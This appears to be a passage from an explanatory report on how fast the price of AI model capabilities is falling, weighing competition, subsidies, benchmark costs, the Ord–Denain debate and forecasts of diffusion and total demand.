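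Gundlach and colleagues compare their figure of 3x per year with an experimental study that found a 3.1x gain in energy efficiency from better models between 2023 and 2025. If that gain took two years, it is only about 1.8x per year, so the study supports their figure less than it first appears to.

It is also doubtful that open-weight prices track costs closely. MIRI used the lowest price among providers as an estimate of cost for the same reason as Gundlach's team, but noted that even the cheapest providers might be losing money. Other evidence suggests that prices can be above cost. The LessWrong version of MIRI's survey includes figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one of the cheapest sellers of its own open-weight models. DeepSeek reported a theoretical profit of 545% over cost, or revenue of about six and a half times its costs. The real margin would have been lower, because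 DeepSeek left out discounts and calculated revenue as if all use were billed at the price of its more expensive model.

A markup, however high, distorts a yearly rate only if it changes over time. Suppose open-weight providers charged twice their costs in April 2024 and exactly their costs in November 2025. Competition would then explain about 1.5x of the yearly fall in open-weight prices, and the contribution of algorithms would drop from 3.2x to about 2.1x.

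Competition may not be the only reason for the gap between closed and open-weight models, either. Closed developers could have made technical improvements that open-weight developers lacked. For instance, OpenAI sells the model that set the record-low price in Roodman and Bye's main example. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than it appears, partly because those developers' own models are rapidly getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

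The decomposition covers average rates and doesn't explain the fastest falls. Hardware and algorithms together account for about 4.6x per year, which leaves a factor of almost 7x unexplained in the top GPQA Diamond band, where costs fell 31x. Technical progress may have been faster at that level, or sellers may have cut their markups. In their LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues wrote that falls of 100x to 1,000x were probably due largely to factors such as competition. They also noted that competition can only push prices down to sellers' costs, while technical progress can continue.

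Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that lower profit margins might explain some of the fall in prices, but that it had found no clear evidence of this. It had not modelled the causes, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that margins held steady. In its review of the year, Epoch took the price cuts as a sign of both more competition and large efficiency gains.

### Are investors subsidising the price?

Some critics think prices have fallen partly because AI companies sell at a loss. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies run large losses, and he expected the price curve to be much flatter if it included those losses. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), a blog post, compares the industry's strategy to that of a drug dealer who gives away the first dose and raises the price once the customer depends on it.

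Subsidies affect the measured rate of decline only if they grow. If sellers broke even in 2023 and charged half their costs by 2026, subsidies would account for a factor of 2 over three years, or 1.26x per year, and Roodman's 13x per year would become about 10x. Even if sellers charged only a tenth of their costs by 2026, about 6x per year would remain. Subsidies could explain a significant part of the fall, but probably not most of it.

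The available evidence suggests that margins rose, at least for one large seller. The venture capital firm Wing, in *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, cites an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38% to about 70% in a year. Its cost per dollar of inference sales would then have fallen from 62 cents to 30 cents. If Anthropic sold a similar mix of products in both years, its costs fell by about twice the factor that its prices did.

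A company can profit on every token and still lose money overall, because it also pays for research and for training new models. Investors may be covering part of those costs, and prices might have to rise if they stopped. Companies that build applications on AI models, and their investors, sometimes pay part of the user's bill too. The blog post quotes Ethan Ding's description of a start-up that charges users $20 a month and gives up its profit margin to grow, and Wing reports that such applications have negative gross margins. These application subsidies don't affect Epoch's data, which use the API prices that application companies pay.

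## What the trend implies for forecasts of AI cost and diffusion

A forecaster can turn a yearly rate of decline into a date with one formula. If the price of a capability is divided by r each year, an F-fold fall takes

years = ln(F) / ln(r).

If an AI model can already do a task for $100, all of it spent on inference, but the task would only be worth automating at $1, the price must fall by a factor of F = 100. At a decline of 5x per year, that would take ln 100 / ln 5 = 4.61 / 1.61 ≈ 2.9 years.

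| Fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Years until $1 | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | Close to Gundlach and colleagues on GPQA Diamond | 2.9 | $4.00 |
| 9x | Slowest trend in Epoch's 2025 study | 2.1 | $1.23 |
| 13x | Roodman's average | 1.8 | $0.59 |
| 50x | Median in Epoch's 2025 study | 1.2 | $0.04 |
| 900x | Fastest trend in Epoch's 2025 study | 0.7 | About $0.0001 |

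The choice of rate affects the forecast price much more than the forecast date. Going from 9x to 900x per year brings a 100-fold price drop forward by about 17 months, but it lowers the forecast price after two years by a factor of 10,000. The 900x rate comes from only seven months of prices, so there is little reason to use it in a two-year forecast.

All five rates assume that the buyer keeps switching to cheaper models. The wait would be 6.3 years at Zhu's first estimate for the whole market, 2.1x per year, and 8.7 years at the revised rate of 1.7x. A customer who stayed with one model would wait about 46 years at Zhu's first matched-model rate, a fall of 0.10 a year in log price, and longer at the revised one.

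A constant rate may be wrong too. Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows from 75x to 4.7x per year in the two years after a model first reaches a performance level. If the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line over that time, its average is halfway between ln(75) and ln(4.7), and the total fall over two years is

e^(2 × (ln 75 + ln 4.7) / 2) = 75 × 4.7 ≈ 350-fold.

If prices fell by a constant 75x per year, they would drop about 5,600-fold (75²) in two years, and a $100 task would cost 2 cents. If the decline slowed as the capability aged, the task would cost 28 cents. With that slowdown, the price would reach $1 after about 1.4 years for a brand-new capability, but a two-year-old capability would need another three years at a steady 4.7x per year. Epoch's older prices fit this pattern poorly, so the slowdown is uncertain.

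### The case for fast diffusion

In its review of 2025, Epoch AI argued that if price trends held, any existing AI capability would soon be very cheap. Roodman and Bye describe a 725-fold price fall in under 18 months, reached with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026, which gives this argument some support. At their average rate of 13x per year, such a fall would take about 2.6 years.

People can also run fairly strong models on their own computers. In 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The small models performed about as well as the best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the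 lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses Epoch's slowest rate to model whether people with small budgets can catch up. Its example user always spends one cent per million tokens. If prices fall 9x per year, that cent pays for a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. The paper assumes that a model ten times larger corresponds to 100 times as much training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), so ninefold growth in size corresponds to 81-fold growth in training compute. Leading developers increase their training compute fivefold a year, and better training algorithms help both sides equally. The user therefore gains on the leaders by a factor of 81 / 5 ≈ 16 each year, until the same budget pays for the best model.

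This result depends heavily on how fast prices fall. At 5x per year, the user gains by a factor of only 25 / 5 = 5, and below √5 ≈ 2.2x per year, the gap in compute grows. Even then, the gap in performance could eventually shrink, because the model assumes that each further increase in compute improves performance less.

The researchers also compared the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that the two groups' scores on a harder version of MMLU had converged. But their theory covers models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The theory also sets a budget per token, so it leaves out the extra cost when better models write more tokens.

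Models that need less compute also let the same chips do more work. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model that carries out tasks. The paper estimates the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, and multiplies that number by how many agents each chip can run.

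Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as 30 to 170 million agents using frontier models, or almost 2 billion using cheaper ones. The low end of the frontier range, 30 to 60 million, is for Claude Fable 5. The same chips could run roughly 30 to 60 times as many agents on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running nonstop, the frontier agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. But the estimate measures hours rather than useful output, and Li and Bye say it is uncertain whether demand will grow fast enough to use so many agents.

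### Dangerous capabilities get cheaper too

Lower prices also let more people afford harmful uses of AI. Epoch AI concluded from its work on consumer hardware that new frontier capabilities will likely become widely available without restrictions in less than a year. Governments would then have little time to control a dangerous capability by regulating only the few companies that first develop it.

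In a recent example from computer security, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the same model matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

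If the cost of such an attack fell 5x per year from $1,000, it would be $200 after one year and $40 after two. At 13x per year, it would be $77 and then $6. These rates come from ordinary benchmarks, and the cost of attacks could fall faster or slower. Well-funded attackers can already afford $1,000, so further price falls would matter most for attackers with little money and for attacks on many targets. Defenders would also benefit from lower prices.

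Price is also only one barrier to misuse. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request or ban a customer, however cheap the model is. The developer of an open-weight model can't take it back once people have downloaded it. Restrictions on closed models can therefore give defenders some time, perhaps six or seven months in this case, to find and fix flaws before similar capabilities are freely available.

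### Why the best models cost more to run

While the cost of a given score fell, the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose by 3x to 18x per year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Both can happen at once because the best model at the end of the year is better than the one at the start. Suppose the cost of any fixed score falls 10x per year, but each year's new best model costs five times as much to run as the previous one did at launch:

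| Score on the benchmark | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (best in year 0) | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 70% (best in year 1) | not available | $50 | $5 |
| 85% (best in year 2) | not available | not available | $250 |

The bill falls from $10 to 10 cents for a customer who is happy with 50%, but rises from $10 to $250 for one who always buys the best model. In the second year, the best model costs 50 times as much as one that matches the previous year's best.

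Part of the progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more. Gundlach and colleagues measured the yearly improvement in scores among models that were the best for their cost, with and without adjusting for the cost of the run. The adjustment cut the improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by only 15% to 20% on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those two benchmarks without directly raising the cost of inference. The range of 3x to 18x is rough because there are only seven observations of record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks.

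### Ord and Denain on whether high costs last

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025), University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that better AI will increasingly mean more expensive inference. He based this on charts that OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that most future gains from this kind of training would require models to write many times more tokens. Unlike a training cost, the cost of those tokens recurs with every use.

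Two months later, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* looked at agents that write software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times how long tasks take people and measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. Ord divided the cost of a task by that length to get an hourly rate, and compared it with about $120 per hour for a human engineer. At their most economical task lengths, the models cost from $0.40 to $40 per hour. The hourly rate was much higher for harder tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks.

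Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and predicted that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend. He noted that the cost figures for OpenAI's models might be several times too high, and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date.

In a February 2026 reply, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agreed that new capabilities can be expensive at first, but doubted that they stay expensive. METR's data included only models that were among the best when released, so it left out the cheaper models that later match them. Denain estimated that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5x to 10x per year. At those rates, a complex web development project that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later. His FrontierMath example, a threefold fall in eight months, is equivalent to about 5x per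 year.

Denain also questioned the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, there were few data points, and developers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since. But he acknowledged weaknesses in his own case. Distilled models tend to be more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Models may also need to be a minimum size to perform well as general agents. He considered Epoch's 2025 price study less than ideal evidence, partly because it left out reasoning models.

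Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that an AI model naturally uses more compute on a larger task, just as a person needs more hours. The problem Ord describes arises only when AI improves by costing more relative to a person doing the same work. The rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured is probably an example of this problem, because each benchmark's questions stayed the same.

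Ord and Denain could both be right. If a new capability first costs ten times as much as human labour, and its cost then falls 10x per year, AI matches the human price after one year. If the next year's new capability starts at 30 times the human price, matching it takes ln(30) / ln(10) ≈ 1.5 years, and if the one after that starts at 90 times, it takes about two years. The delay between a capability's first appearance and its practical use would then grow, as Ord predicts, even with costs falling as fast as Denain says. If new capabilities always started at ten times the human price, the delay would stay at one year. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether starting costs are rising relative to human labour, which cannot be determined from Ord's data.

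### Checking, retries and total spending

Businesses pay for finished work, and inference is only part of the cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader argued that the full cost of open-ended work, including retries, checking and human approval, probably falls much more slowly than 13x per year. If a person checks every attempt and rejects the failures, the expected cost is

cost of finished work = (inference + checking) / probability of success.

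Suppose each attempt at the $100 task costs $40 in inference and $10 in checking, and half of the attempts succeed. The average cost per success is ($40 + $10) / 0.5 = $100. If inference becomes 100 times cheaper, that falls only to ($0.40 + $10) / 0.5 = $20.80. Even free inference would leave it at $20, so reaching $1 would also require much cheaper checking.

Using more tokens per task can also cancel out a lower price per token. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Zhu concluded that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because token use had grown faster than token prices fell. Zhu's later estimates do not show whether the price per task is rising or falling.

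Total spending can rise even when each task gets cheaper. CatalystNeuro calls this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it. Much useful work, such as reading every paper on a topic, needs only a good enough model applied thousands of times, and becomes worthwhile once the price is low. Stewart puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion by October 2026 and OpenAI's at $40 billion. According to Li and Bye, leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year.

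Growing demand could also slow the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that token use was growing about 10x per year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed-size model was growing 3.4x. A shortage would raise the price of frontier models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, though Epoch expected these to match the current frontier quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) found faster growth in the capacity to run agents, but still less than half the estimated growth in token use.

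Li and Bye also consider the opposite possibility, a glut. If only a fifth of the computing power in their estimate served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. At the recent growth rate, developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, sellers would have to leave chips idle or cut prices.
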